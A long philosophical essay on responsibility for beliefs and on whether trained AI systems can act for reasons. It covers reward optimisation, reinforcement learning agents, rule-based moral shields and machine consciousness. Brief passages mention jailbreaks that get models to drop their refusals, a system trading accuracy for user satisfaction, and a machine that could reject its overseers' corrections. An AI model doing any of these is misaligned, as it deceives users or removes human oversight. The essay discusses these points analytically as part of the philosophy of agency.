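In *What We Owe to Each Other*, T. M. Scanlon distinguished beliefs from states like headaches and hunger. He called beliefs, intentions and many emotions "judgment-sensitive attitudes", which an ideally rational person forms when she judges that there is sufficient reason for them and loses when she judges that there isn't. Ines may see no reason to be hungry an hour after dinner, but it isn't irrational of her to be hungry anyway. But if she saw no reason to think that the soup was vegan and still thought so, she would be making a mistake.

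Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, explains why people are answerable for their beliefs and intentions, meaning that others can rightly ask for their reasons. She draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who noted that we can ask "Why?" of anyone who acts intentionally. "No particular reason" is an acceptable answer, just as "none" is an acceptable answer when someone asks how much money you have in your pocket. But if you have no pockets, the question rests on a false assumption. Hieronymi suggests that asking "Why?" assumes that a person has settled some question for herself. Someone who intends to go out has settled whether to go out, and someone who believes that the soup is vegan has settled whether it is. A person with a headache hasn't settled anything by having it, so it makes no sense to ask for her reasons for having it.

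This also explains why Ines can't earn the $500 million. The money bears on whether it would be good to believe that the United States is a colony. To believe it, she would have to settle whether the United States is a colony, and the money is irrelevant to that. She could try to make herself believe it, perhaps by hypnosis, but inducing the belief that way would be an ordinary action.

Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, argues that people can no more intend at will than believe at will. In Kavka's example, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars to intend to drink a toxin. The person can't form the intention for the money, because the money is no reason to drink the toxin. But people are to blame for some intentions, such as Rupert's intention to poison his aunt. McHugh uses this kind of comparison to reject his third claim, arguing that if responsibility for intentions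 doesn't require voluntary control, there is little reason to think responsibility for beliefs does.

Beliefs can be morally objectionable, because they show how a person sees others. If Ines's friend believed, without evidence, that she held her principles just to get attention, she might resent the belief even if he never acted on it.

### Responding to evidence

Being answerable for a belief in Hieronymi's minimal sense isn't enough for blame. A man with a paranoid delusion might believe that his neighbours are poisoning his soup. He has settled the question of whether they are, and he will give his reasons if someone asks, but most people wouldn't blame him for the belief.

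McHugh explains why by applying Fischer and Ravizza's theory of action to belief. On his account, a person is responsible for a belief only if it comes from a mechanism of her own, such as perception, memory or reasoning, that is receptive and reactive to evidence. This means that if the evidence were different, she would recognise the difference in a comprehensible way and adjust her belief.

The deluded man lacks receptivity. If a laboratory finds no poison in his soup, he concludes that the laboratory is part of the plot. A manager might instead lack reactivity if he sincerely judges that women are as good at engineering as men, but at some level still believes they aren't, and this belief affects whom he hires. McHugh compares such alienated beliefs to irresistible compulsions. The manager may have to take steps to get rid of his belief, but he isn't responsible for it in the ordinary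 way. A mother who believes through wishful thinking that her son is innocent *can* be responsible for her belief, provided strong enough evidence would change her mind.

The test for reactivity has to change when we apply it to beliefs. Fischer and Ravizza would test whether a concertgoer could decline a ticket by imagining a higher price. We can't test beliefs by raising the reward for holding them, because someone whose beliefs changed with the reward would be violating the norms that govern belief. We have to vary the evidence instead. McHugh thinks it would be arbitrary to require that someone be able to ignore a set of norms in order to be responsible under them.

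People also respond to evidence more directly than they act on reasons. Ines can see that she ought to help Clara and still have to make herself go. But when she reads the packet and recognises that the soup contains beef fat, she thereby believes it, without a further act of will. McHugh argues that reasoning has to work like this. If Ines could reach a belief only by first intending to have it, she would have to reach that intention by reasoning too, which would require another intention, so she could never begin.

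Delusion is hard to distinguish from ordinary stubbornness. A conspiracy theorist may also explain away all the evidence people show him. If no evidence could change his mind, McHugh's condition seems to excuse him, which looks too generous. But he may still be responsible through tracing, as the bigot was, if he became this way by ignoring good evidence for years.

### Can benefits be reasons to believe?

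According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, the debate about what people may believe got its name from an 1877 essay by the mathematician William Clifford, who held that everyone is always obliged to have sufficient evidence for every belief. In his best-known example, a shipowner stifles his doubts about an old ship, sincerely comes to believe it is safe, and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

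William James took a more permissive view in *The Will to Believe* (1896). He held that a person may believe something beyond what the evidence supports if the question matters to her, she can't avoid taking a side, and the evidence can't settle it. For example, if you wait for proof that a new acquaintance likes you, you may seem so cold that he never does, whereas trusting that he likes you can help make it true.

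Pragmatists hold that the benefits of a belief can be reasons to hold it, even against the evidence. Suppose a seriously ill man probably won't recover, but would live a year longer if he believed he would. The extra year seems to count in favour of the belief. He can't form the belief simply because it would give him that year, but perhaps this is just a limitation of his, like that of someone too frightened of spiders to pick one up for a large reward. Evidentialists, who think only evidence can be a reason for belief, answer that the extra year is a reason to *get himself* to believe, just as a prize for sneezing would be a reason to sniff pepper.

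Both sides can agree that the man should try hypnosis if it would work, so it is hard to see what would settle the dispute. But the answer has little effect on who counts as epistemically responsible, meaning answerable to the norms of evidence and good reasoning. Even if the extra year is a reason to believe, the man isn't reasoning badly when he fails to respond to it.

Benefits and harms may have a smaller role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McHugh allows considerations other than evidence to count among a person's reasons when the evidence permits a belief without compelling it. Some philosophers also think that higher stakes call for more evidence. If a guest has a severe nut allergy, Ines's friend should check more than the front of the packet before concluding that the soup is safe for the guest.

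### How much of what follows must a believer accept?

A believer also has to respond to relations among her own beliefs. On Millar's view, she ought not to hold a belief while reaching any verdict other than belief on what it implies. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman doubted that logic provides such rules. He argued that logic concerns which propositions follow from which, and that we need a separate theory of which beliefs to adopt or drop.

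The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* illustrates one of Harman's objections with the belief "I am wearing blue socks". This implies "I am wearing blue socks or pigs can fly", and further alternatives could be added endlessly. Harman thought it would be unreasonable to fill a limited mind with such trivia, and he called the rule against doing so the principle of clutter avoidance. Other consequences are interesting but impossible to work out in practice. For example, a theorem might follow from the axioms of arithmetic even though its shortest proof has more steps than there are protons in the visible universe.

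Millar's version avoids the clutter problem, since Ines gives no verdict on flying pigs unless the question comes up. We can deal with the theorem by limiting her commitment to consequences she could reasonably be expected to see. But the preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson published in 1965, concerns consequences that a believer does see.

Suppose Ines writes a book about food production that makes 100 independent claims. She has researched them so thoroughly that she is 99 per cent confident of each. In the preface, she says that the book probably contains a mistake. To find the probability that all 100 claims are true, we multiply 0.99 by itself 100 times:

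0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

So the book has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no false claims, and about a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. Ines seems right to believe each claim, and also right to believe that at least one is false, but these 101 beliefs can't all be true. She has no evidence against any particular claim, and if she gave up all 100, she would on average lose 99 true beliefs to get rid of one false one.

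The philosopher John MacFarlane accepts that someone in this position faces a real conflict of norms and will fall short whatever she does. This seems harsh, since Ines has handled her evidence without error. A better diagnosis is that small doubts add up. Hartry Field proposes that a person's doubt about a conclusion shouldn't exceed the sum of her doubts about the premises it follows from. If she doubts each of two premises by 1 per cent, she should doubt the conclusion by at most 2 per cent. With 100 such premises, the doubts add up to 100 per cent, and Field's rule no longer requires any confidence in the conclusion.

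| Number of claims, each held at 99 per cent | Probability that all are true, if they are independent | Lowest confidence Field's rule allows that all are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98.0% | 98% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 90% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0% |

In a lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 99 per cent chance of losing, but the chance that they all lose is the minimum, zero.

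So a weaker commitment than Millar's still holds. A person shouldn't be more confident of a claim than of anything she can see it implies. When a conclusion follows from several claims together, her doubt about the conclusion shouldn't exceed the sum of her doubts about those claims. She can comply by becoming either more confident of the conclusion or less confident of a premise, so this commitment has the same wide-scope form as Broome's requirements.

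For short arguments, the weaker commitment is almost as strict as Millar's. Suppose the friend is 99 per cent sure that he used the stock cubes from the blue packet and, having read the label, 99 per cent sure that those cubes contain beef fat. He should then be at least 98 per cent sure that the soup contains beef fat, so he can't justify still calling it vegan by saying that everyone makes mistakes.

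### What a responsible believer must be able to do

People form many beliefs without any reasoning. If Ines glances at a wall, she will probably just find herself believing it is white. McHugh thinks she can still hold this belief for a reason, as long as she is disposed to reason from how the wall looks to what colour it is, for instance if someone challenges her. If she learned that her eyesight was faulty, she could reconsider.

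The philosopher Adam Leite holds that people are accountable for their beliefs if they can determine them by weighing reasons in deliberation, even without voluntary control. *The Reasons-Responsiveness Account of Doxastic Responsibility and the Basing Relation* argues against McHugh that a belief can be responsive to reasons in his sense without the believer being responsible for it. It seems to matter whether the reasons a person gives are the ones her belief is actually based on. If a friend cites the label as his reason for believing his soup is vegan, but would believe this whatever the label said, he is making excuses for his belief rather than explaining why he holds it.

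An epistemically responsible believer must be able to recognise evidence that bears on a question and let it settle the question. She must be able to change her mind when the evidence changes, even when nobody rewards her for it. When challenged, she must be able to check a belief against her actual reasons for holding it. And when she sees that her beliefs conflict, she must be able to work out from the evidence which deserves less confidence. None of these abilities requires her to have chosen her beliefs.

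## Can a trained system act for a reason, or only in line with one?

Suppose two shopping programs have learned from a year of Ines's grocery orders, and both skip a tin of beef soup. The ingredient program has learned to leave out anything whose label lists an animal product. The colour program has learned to leave out red tins, because all the beef soups in last year's data came in red tins. Ines couldn't tell the programs apart by looking at her deliveries. But if the manufacturer switched to green tins, the colour program would start buying beef soup.

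The reason not to buy the soup is that it contains beef. Both programs act in accordance with that reason, meaning only that they do what it favours. An agent acts *for* a reason only if the reason guides what it does. The colour program clearly fails this test, but it is harder to say what more, if anything, the ingredient program would need to pass it.

### Why a cause is not enough

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that acting for a reason involves causation. Ines might have two reasons to go to a party, to see Clara and to hear the band, but go only because of Clara. Davidson thought this was true if her desire to see Clara and her belief that Clara would be there together caused her to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a view of this kind as the standard theory, though some critics want to explain agency without treating mental states as causes.

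Davidson later pointed out that causation isn't enough. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused him to let go, and they would have justified letting go from his selfish point of view, but he didn't let go for that reason. Philosophers call such a sequence a deviant causal chain. Davidson said that the reason must cause the action "in the right way", and doubted that anyone could spell out what that way was.

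Programs can have deviant chains too. Suppose a bug makes a third program crash whenever a label contains the word "beef". The beef in the soup causes it not to buy the soup, but the program would also crash over a beef tomato. Similarly, the climber's hands would have slipped even if letting go had been the worst thing for him. One popular fix is to require that the action come from an ability to do what reasons of that kind favour. The ingredient program seems to have such an ability, because it would buy the beef tomato and refuse the soup in any tin.

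This makes it seem that an agent acts for a reason when its actions depend reliably on the right facts. Critics of machine agency think something else is missing.

### Rules, motives and caring

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, while a machine can only follow rules. This counts against a machine whose programmers have written its moral rules in advance. A trained network also follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, which programmers can write without stating a moral code. If following rules at that level ruled out moral judgement, humans would lack it too, since nerve cells presumably obey physical laws.

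Their other objection grants that a machine might make the same decisions as a good soldier, or better ones. It then runs roughly as follows:

1. To act for a reason, an agent must have a belief and a desire that lead it to act, or must take some consideration to count in favour of acting.
2. Machines have no beliefs or desires and can't take anything to count in favour of anything.
3. So machines can't act for the right reasons.
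4. A decision to kill that isn't made for the right reasons is morally deficient, even if it is the correct decision.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which is plausible for a missile but needs support if it is to cover every machine anyone could train. Human brains are physical mechanisms and meet the condition in premise 1, so being a physical mechanism can't be what prevents a machine from meeting it. Premise 4 is also doubtful, because people normally complain about whoever laid a landmine, not about the landmine's motives.

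The American philosopher John Haugeland gave a reason to accept something like premise 2. He wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He thought that understanding requires a stake in getting things right. In later work he gave the example of a chess player who seems to see a bishop on a square that no bishop could have reached. She has to look again, check whether someone has knocked the board, or conclude that this isn't a game of chess. Someone who ignored such things wouldn't be seeing the pieces as chess pieces.

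Ines has a stake of this sort in what she eats. If a packet says "vegan" on the front and lists whey on the back, she wants to know which is right. A program could also check further when two labels conflict, and many systems that write code already rerun their work when a test fails, but Haugeland would ask whether the outcome matters to the system or only to the people who use it. His objection therefore applies to any machine to which nothing matters. That may well include all present machines, but training as such doesn't seem to rule out a stake. Humans have one because their lives can go well or badly. If having a stake also requires feelings, the objection becomes one about consciousness, which needs separate treatment.

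### The argument from optimisation

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no amount of improvement could help, because the way developers build language models makes them incapable of responding to norms. The target is models that developers train by reinforcement learning on people's preferences. The argument has five steps:

1. Norms can govern a system only if it treats some boundaries as absolute, and only if a threat to one of them can halt whatever the system is doing.
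2. Training combines everything the developers value into a single number, so the system can trade any value for enough of another.
3. A system that always produces its highest-scoring output can't halt. It can only move on to the next best output.
4. Language models are optimisers through and through, in that maximising a score fully determines everything they do.
5. So norms can't govern language models.

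If accuracy adds 100 to the score, for example, Sarma expects the system to give up accuracy for 101 points of user satisfaction. The halt in premise 1 must also work without reasoning. A monitor that reasoned about whether the system had gone wrong would depend on the capacity it was monitoring, so it would need another monitor, and so on. Sarma models the halt on the pain that makes you pull your hand off a hot stove before you have thought about it.

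The weakest step is premise 4. Developers use the score to train a model, but once its parameters are fixed, the model doesn't have to calculate a reward to produce the next token. Sarma relies on the same distinction to exempt humans. Evolution selected brains for reproductive success, but a brain runs the mechanisms evolution left behind without calculating reproductive success at every step. A trained network likewise runs whatever mechanisms training left behind.

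Premise 2 doesn't tell us what those mechanisms are. Suppose a developer trains a shopping program with one point for every pound saved and a penalty of 100 points for every animal product, and that no choice in training ever saves more than £50. The developer might end up with either of these programs:

| Program | How it chooses | Score in training | What it does if beef would save £150 |
|---|---|---|---|
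| Weighing program | Adds up savings and penalties, and takes the highest total | Highest possible | Buys the beef |
| Excluding program | Removes animal products, then takes the cheapest of the rest | Highest possible | Still refuses |

A single score thus rewards both programs equally, though only one of them makes trade-offs. Further training on larger savings could turn the excluding program into the weighing one. But that would change the program, much as years of indoctrination might change Ines, and such a change wouldn't show that she would give up her present principles for a large enough gain.

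Sarma also cites jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what it normally refuses to do. They are good evidence that many models' refusals are fragile, but not that every trained refusal must be. A skilled manipulator can also talk people out of their principles.

Premise 1 is too demanding in any case. When Ines puts helping an injured friend ahead of her promise to help Clara, she is still responding to a norm. The alarm raises a different difficulty, because a reflex can detect heat, but someone has to think or look something up to detect that a lawyer's brief cites a case that doesn't exist. A reflex can also malfunction as easily as a train of thought, so relying on a reflex stops the regress without making the system trustworthy.

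Sarma intends the conclusion to cover every wholly optimising system, present or future, and leaves open whether engineers could build a different kind. If the points above are right, the argument doesn't apply to language models. It better fits a program that calculates the highest-scoring action each time it acts, yet some philosophers regard such programs as the best candidates for acting on reasons.

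### Learning from rewards

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) defends engineers' habit of calling reinforcement learning systems "agents". In supervised learning, a system learns to match each input with the correct output, as when it labels photographs of dogs. In reinforcement learning, an output can be worth producing because of what it leads to. A warehouse robot may get no reward for fetching a trolley, but it can learn to fetch one because this lets it collect a bigger reward later. Butlin argues that this sensitivity to instrumental value gives such systems goals and makes them agents in a minimal sense.

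Reinforcement learning comes in two main forms. In model-free learning, the system learns how good each action tends to be in each situation, but it doesn't represent what the action will bring about. In model-based learning, the system represents which outcomes follow from which actions and how valuable those outcomes are, and it uses both to choose what to do.

Imagine a robot at a junction. The left aisle leads to oat milk, worth 10 points, and the right aisle to rice milk, worth 6. A model-free robot might update its value for an aisle after each trip by this rule:

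new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value)

After many trips its values will be close to 10 for left and 6 for right, so it turns left. Now suppose the shop has too much oat milk, so fetching more is worth nothing. The robot keeps turning left, and its value for left falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3, 6.6 and then 5.9. It turns right only after these five wasted trips. If a model-based robot learns that oat milk is now worth 0, it compares 0 with 6 and turns right immediately.

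Psychologists use a similar test on animals. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unattractive, and see whether the rat presses less before it could have learned that pressing now brings something bad. If it does, the food's value was guiding the rat, not just habit.

Butlin argues in a later article, which Dung discusses in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, that model-based systems can act for reasons. The model-based robot represents a fact that counts in favour of turning right, given its goal, and turns right on the basis of that fact. The model-free robot has no comparable representation to act on. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) requires less than Butlin does, arguing that even model-free systems can have a kind of intent that resembles the fast, automatic thinking psychologists call System 1.

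It isn't obvious where language models belong. Pre-training alone resembles supervised learning, so on Butlin's view it probably wouldn't produce an agent. Reinforcement learning adds rewards for whole answers or completed tasks, so early tokens can matter because of what they make possible later. Developers mostly use model-free methods for this, but we can't tell from the training method alone how the trained system works. It might still have learned to compare outcomes, for instance by writing out what each option would lead to before choosing one.

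Butlin's condition also covers only reasons that come from an agent's goals. Rupert would easily meet it when he buys poison to kill his aunt. *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (Wright and Sparks, 2023) objects to this purely instrumental conception of rationality. It discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should remain uncertain about what people want and keep trying to find out. This would stop a machine from single-mindedly pursuing a badly specified goal, but people sometimes want things that aren't worth having. Wright and Sparks conclude that machines should respond to normative reasons for adopting one end and not another. An assistant that helped Rupert would respond to his desires, but not to the reasons against killing anyone.

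### Agency by degrees

Dung thinks the question of whether a system is an agent usually needs more than a yes or no answer. On his account, agency has five dimensions, and a system can score high on one and low on another.

| Dimension | What it measures | A chatbot without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether the system keeps seeking certain states, and whether it chooses actions by the value of their outcomes | Has at least a minimal goal, such as predicting text accurately |
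| Autonomy | Whether it starts acting by itself and learns things its designers didn't build in | Waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy | Whether it affects the world without human help | Only produces text |
| Planning | How far ahead it can coordinate its actions | Limited, especially if it carries nothing over between conversations |
| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons | Uncertain |

Tools raise a chatbot's efficacy at once, but they don't automatically raise its score for intentionality.

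Dung thinks Butlin's standard for acting on reasons is too low. When Ines reaches for a cup, her brain works out how to move her arm, and some of these calculations may compare possible outcomes. If comparing outcomes were enough, those calculations would count as reasons for which she acts, though she can't reflect on them or even notice them. Dung instead proposes two conditions that are together sufficient. The first is that the system has beliefs, meaning informational states that it can combine with different goals and revise in light of new evidence. The second is that it can reflect on its reasons as reasons, and endorse or reject them as a result.

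He leaves open whether an agent could act for reasons without this kind of reflection. There is some reason to think that it could. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery even though he sincerely believes that this is wrong. Several philosophers have argued that Huck acts for a good moral reason, Jim's humanity, without recognising it as one. If they are right, an artificial agent might also respond to a moral reason that it couldn't name. Unlike Huck, a language model can easily write a paragraph endorsing its reasons, but only tests can show whether the reasons it gives influence what it does.

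### Reasons as default rules

Some researchers have tried to avoid this uncertainty by writing the reasons down. Many of them draw on the philosopher John Horty, who treats reasons as default rules. A default rule supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. Given the rule "birds fly", for example, it is sensible to infer that a bird can fly until you learn that it is a penguin.

Suppose Ines has promised to meet Clara for lunch, and on the way she sees a child drowning in a canal. She can't do both. The facts are P (she promised), D (a child is drowning) and ¬(L ∧ R), which means that she can't both have lunch (L) and rescue the child (R). There are two default rules:

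- **Lunch rule:** P → L. If she has promised to have lunch, that is a reason to have lunch.
- **Rescue rule:** D → R. If a child is drowning, that is a reason to rescue the child.

The rescue rule has priority. Horty calls any selection of the rules a scenario, and he asks which scenario an ideal reasoner would adopt. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) sets out his definitions. A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in the scenario. It is conflicted if the negation of its conclusion follows from those same facts and conclusions. It is defeated if a triggered rule with higher priority contradicts it. A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is "proper" if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it.

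Both rules are triggered in every scenario here, because P and D are among the facts. The rescue rule always defeats the lunch rule. That leaves four scenarios to check:

| Scenario | Conflicted rules | Binding rules | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | Rescue | No |
| Lunch | Rescue | None | No |
| Rescue | Lunch | Rescue | Yes |
| Lunch and rescue | Both | None | No |

The only proper scenario contains just the rescue rule, so Ines ought to rescue the child. The lunch rule is still triggered, which fits the idea that her promise remains a reason even though a more important reason defeats it.

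Without the priority, neither rule would defeat the other, and there would be two proper scenarios, one for lunch and one for the rescue. Horty considers two readings of this result. Ines might have two obligations that she can't meet together, or a single obligation to do one or the other. The logic doesn't imply that the child matters more unless someone has put this into the priorities. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), priorities can come from further default rules, and the theory also covers exclusionary reasons like those Raz described. But the reasoning must always start from rules that somebody supplied or that the system has learned.

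### Teaching reasons to a learning agent

Baum and colleagues propose a way for a reinforcement learning agent to acquire such rules. They use the reward only for deliveries and place a filter, which they call a moral shield, between the agent and its possible actions. Adding a reward for good behaviour would be simpler, but someone would have to decide how many delivered parcels a life is worth. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), rewarding outcomes fits naturally with consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong.

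Their example is a small grid with two shores joined by a narrow bridge. The agent has to take a package across as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and the agent will push someone in if it walks into them on the bridge. The agent can move, wait, or pull a person in a neighbouring square out of the water.

The agent begins with no moral rules, so the shield lets every action through. If the agent ignores a drowning person, a moral judge (a human or another program) tells it that it should have rescued the person *because* they were drowning. The agent then adds a rule that links drowning to rescue. A similar correction can teach it to wait when someone is on the bridge.

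Now suppose one person is drowning and another is on the bridge, blocking the way. The agent has both rules but no priority between them, so it picks one at random. If it picks the waiting rule, the shield blocks the step towards the bridge and the agent stays on the shore. The judge again tells it to rescue the drowning person, and the agent ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule. The next time this happens, it goes to the rescue.

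This way of learning is appealing because people often correct one another by pointing to a reason. But each correction makes the new rule outrank every rule the agent was following at the time, including any that had nothing to do with the mistake. If two judges disagreed, the agent could also end up with two rules that each outrank the other, which the logic doesn't allow. Baum and colleagues recognise that inconsistent feedback is a problem, but they leave both that problem and any evaluation of the system for later work.

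*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to other kinds of AI, including language models. In GRACE, a moral module uses explicit rules to work out which types of action are permissible. A decision module, which can contain almost any AI system, then chooses a specific action, and a guard blocks the action if it doesn't fit a permissible type.

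Their main example is an imaginary therapy assistant. A patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself. The assistant has a rule that protects private information, including his location, so it does nothing. After a human advisor corrects it, the assistant acquires a rule that requires it to report foreseeable harm, and this rule outranks the privacy rule. Later a patient sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. Another rule requires the assistant to follow patients' wishes, and it has no ranking relative to the reporting rule. The moral module therefore permits either course, and the decision module chooses between them.

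Jahn and colleagues present this as a strength because the decision module can estimate how serious the danger is. It also means that the hardest moral question in the example is left to this module, which is designed to pursue the system's practical goals.

### Is representing a reason the same as responding to it?

A sign by the canal that says "Deep water" represents a reason not to swim there, but it doesn't respond to anything. The agent on the grid comes much closer to responding to reasons, because its rescue rule makes it interrupt its delivery only if a person is drowning. The route from the fact to the action isn't deviant either, because the agent will go wherever the drowning person is.

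It does less well on receptivity. In the example, the environment supplies labels such as "a person is drowning", and the designers specify which moves count as a rescue. For people, noticing such things is often the hard part. A language model might read a patient's message and produce the labels, but then the system would be only as receptive as the language model.

The agent also doesn't grasp why drowning matters. If the judge told it to wait because someone was wearing a red coat, it would add that rule just as readily. It is like the atheist who can sort foods into kosher and non-kosher but sees no reason to avoid pork. Jahn and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They take an "as-if approach" to moral agency and say they aren't committed to the view that their system is a moral agent.

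Sarma thinks GRACE supports the case against machines, because developers would need a separate moral module only if the system inside couldn't respond to norms itself. On this view, managing an instrument externally doesn't turn it into an agent. But we could also ask whether the whole system, including the module, is an agent. Some parts of a human brain restrain impulses that arise in others, and nobody concludes that Ines is an externally managed instrument when she resists the pizza. A better ground for doubt is that the moral module accepts the reasons it is given without checking them.

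Explicit rules aren't necessary for responding to reasons either. The ingredient program may contain nothing that anyone could read as "beef is a reason not to buy". Its sensitivity to ingredients might be spread over thousands of parameters. Ines, too, walks past the cheese counter without thinking of a rule. Explicit rules offer a way to find out which considerations made a difference, which is hard to do with an ordinary network. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that the usual methods for explaining such networks yield causal explanations at best. To give an agent's reasons, we must assume that it has recognisable concerns and beliefs, and the article denies that these opaque models have them.

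An agent that understood why drowning matters would have grounds for rejecting some corrections. If a judge told it to ignore drowning people in red coats, it could see that coat colour has nothing to do with the reason for rescuing them. The grid agent cannot do this. The system inside GRACE could in principle challenge a rule, but the advisor always has the final say. Developers have good reason to keep it that way for now, because a machine that could reject bad corrections could also reject good ones.

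## Are consciousness, self-awareness or independence from designers required?

The agent on the grid pulls people out of the water, but it has never been frightened or short of breath. In 2021 the philosopher Carissa Véliz argued that algorithms can't be moral agents because they feel nothing. She compared them to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that work and behave exactly as humans do but have no experiences.

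### Must a moral agent feel anything?

Véliz is concerned with phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with toothache. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, which a state has if the information in it is available for reasoning and controlling action. Both sides can agree that moral agents need access to information, so the dispute is about whether they must also be able to feel.

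Véliz thinks feeling matters partly because it motivates people. When they consider an action, they imagine the pleasure or pain it might cause, and this moves them to act or hold back. Feeling also helps them understand other people. In her view, a competent moral agent doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain, but does need some sense of what pleasure and pain are.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an agent could, without feeling anything, have each of four capacities that moral agency requires: intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

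To act intentionally, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe for years that Switzerland is a country without the belief feeling like anything, and can want a pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling any craving for it. Many philosophers define desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, and an unfeeling machine could have states that play this role.

Semler thinks that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can still have the concept of sandpaper. Similarly, an agent that had never been in pain could know that people in pain want it to stop, and how pain affects their behaviour. Raffaele Rodogno objects that moral concepts are like colour concepts. A blind woman with a device that detects light frequencies could sort objects by colour, but he thinks she wouldn't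 grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler replies that she could learn about these effects, and that denying she has the concept of red is too strict.

Semler thinks an unfeeling agent could be receptive and reactive to moral reasons. It could detect pain from its signs in the brain, or learn of it from someone else. If the quickest way home would injure a bystander, it could treat the injury as a reason not to go that way. Véliz says a moral agent must "feel the pull" of such reasons. But people sometimes decide well without feeling any pull, and sometimes they have to resist a pull to decide well.

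Semler borrows a list of abilities involved in moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, and do the same for similar acts. None of these abilities obviously depends on feeling. Semler adds that people can understand things they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and people who can't imagine how an octopus feels can see why it is wrong to make one suffer.

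The argument about understanding is the weakest of the four. Véliz claims only that a moral agent needs some experience to build on, and people who have never been refugees have still been afraid and homesick. Similarly, a child can learn almost any word from a dictionary, but only if she already knows some others. Semler acknowledges this gap and calls her claim partly speculative, but she thinks her opponents should explain why only experience could provide moral understanding.

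They could explain it with the example of an unfeeling agent that is asked why it is wrong to kick a dog. The agent can answer that kicking causes pain, and it can extend this answer to cats. If asked what is bad about pain, it can say that animals try to avoid it. But a robot vacuum cleaner avoids stairs, and nobody thinks stairs are bad for it in the way that pain is bad for a dog. A large part of what is bad about pain is how it feels, and the agent would have to take people's word for that. Semler could reply that everyone's explanations end somewhere, and that humans can't add much to "it hurts", but humans know from experience what they mean by it.

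This gap affects some moral reasons more than others. An unfeeling agent could probably understand that Ines's promise gives Clara a say over how Ines spends her Saturday. It would have a poorer grasp of why Clara's loneliness matters. Since receptivity to reasons comes in degrees, such an agent might be more accountable for breaking promises than for cruelty.

Véliz's point about motivation is easier to answer. Semler observes that most philosophers deny that people act only for their own pleasure. If people sometimes help others without expecting to feel good, a desire for someone else's welfare can apparently motivate an agent by itself. These people have other feelings, so the example isn't decisive, but it fits the view that desires are states that produce action. On that view, a machine could "give a damn", in Haugeland's phrase, about whether Ines gets the right food, even if nothing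 could go well or badly for the machine itself. It would then be a moral agent although nobody could wrong it, which is the reverse of a newborn baby's situation.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues against the consciousness requirement on the grounds that people are good at judging which beings are moral agents, although they often don't know which non-human beings are conscious. This doesn't prove much, because people who can tell that an octopus isn't a moral agent without knowing whether it is conscious can perhaps do so only because it lacks some other necessary capacity. In the same way, we can tell that a triangle isn't a square without measuring its angles, even though a square must have right angles.

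### Knowing that the agent is oneself

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, ask which of the usual conditions on responsibility would be hardest for a machine to meet. One condition is control, which they understand as responsiveness to reasons, and they see no barrier in principle to a machine having it. Another is an epistemic condition, which requires an agent to be aware of what it is doing, whether this is right or wrong, what the consequences will be, and what else it could do. This awareness needn't occupy the agent's attention. A driver who gets home safely while daydreaming was aware of the other cars in the relevant sense, because information about them guided his driving and he could easily have called it to mind.

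Machines already predict consequences and compare alternatives, sometimes better than people do. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that to tell right from wrong, a machine needs only a function that gives a verdict on each action in each set of circumstances, which it could improve through feedback. This seems insufficient, because an agent could reach the right verdicts without seeing the reasons for them, like the atheist who can sort kosher food. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think the real difficulty for a machine is being aware of its own actions.

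Anscombe pointed out that if a man asked why he is ringing a bell says he didn't know he was ringing it, he wasn't ringing it intentionally. To ring it intentionally, he has to know that *he* is ringing it. In Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's main example, a new substance changes the colour of people's noses if they have COVID-19. Marta takes it, but a trick of the light hides the change from her, and she sets off for the cinema. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. She hears and believes this, but doesn't realise that she is that Marta. She knows that Marta is doing something wrong, but she isn't responsible for it because she can't yet think "I am doing something wrong".

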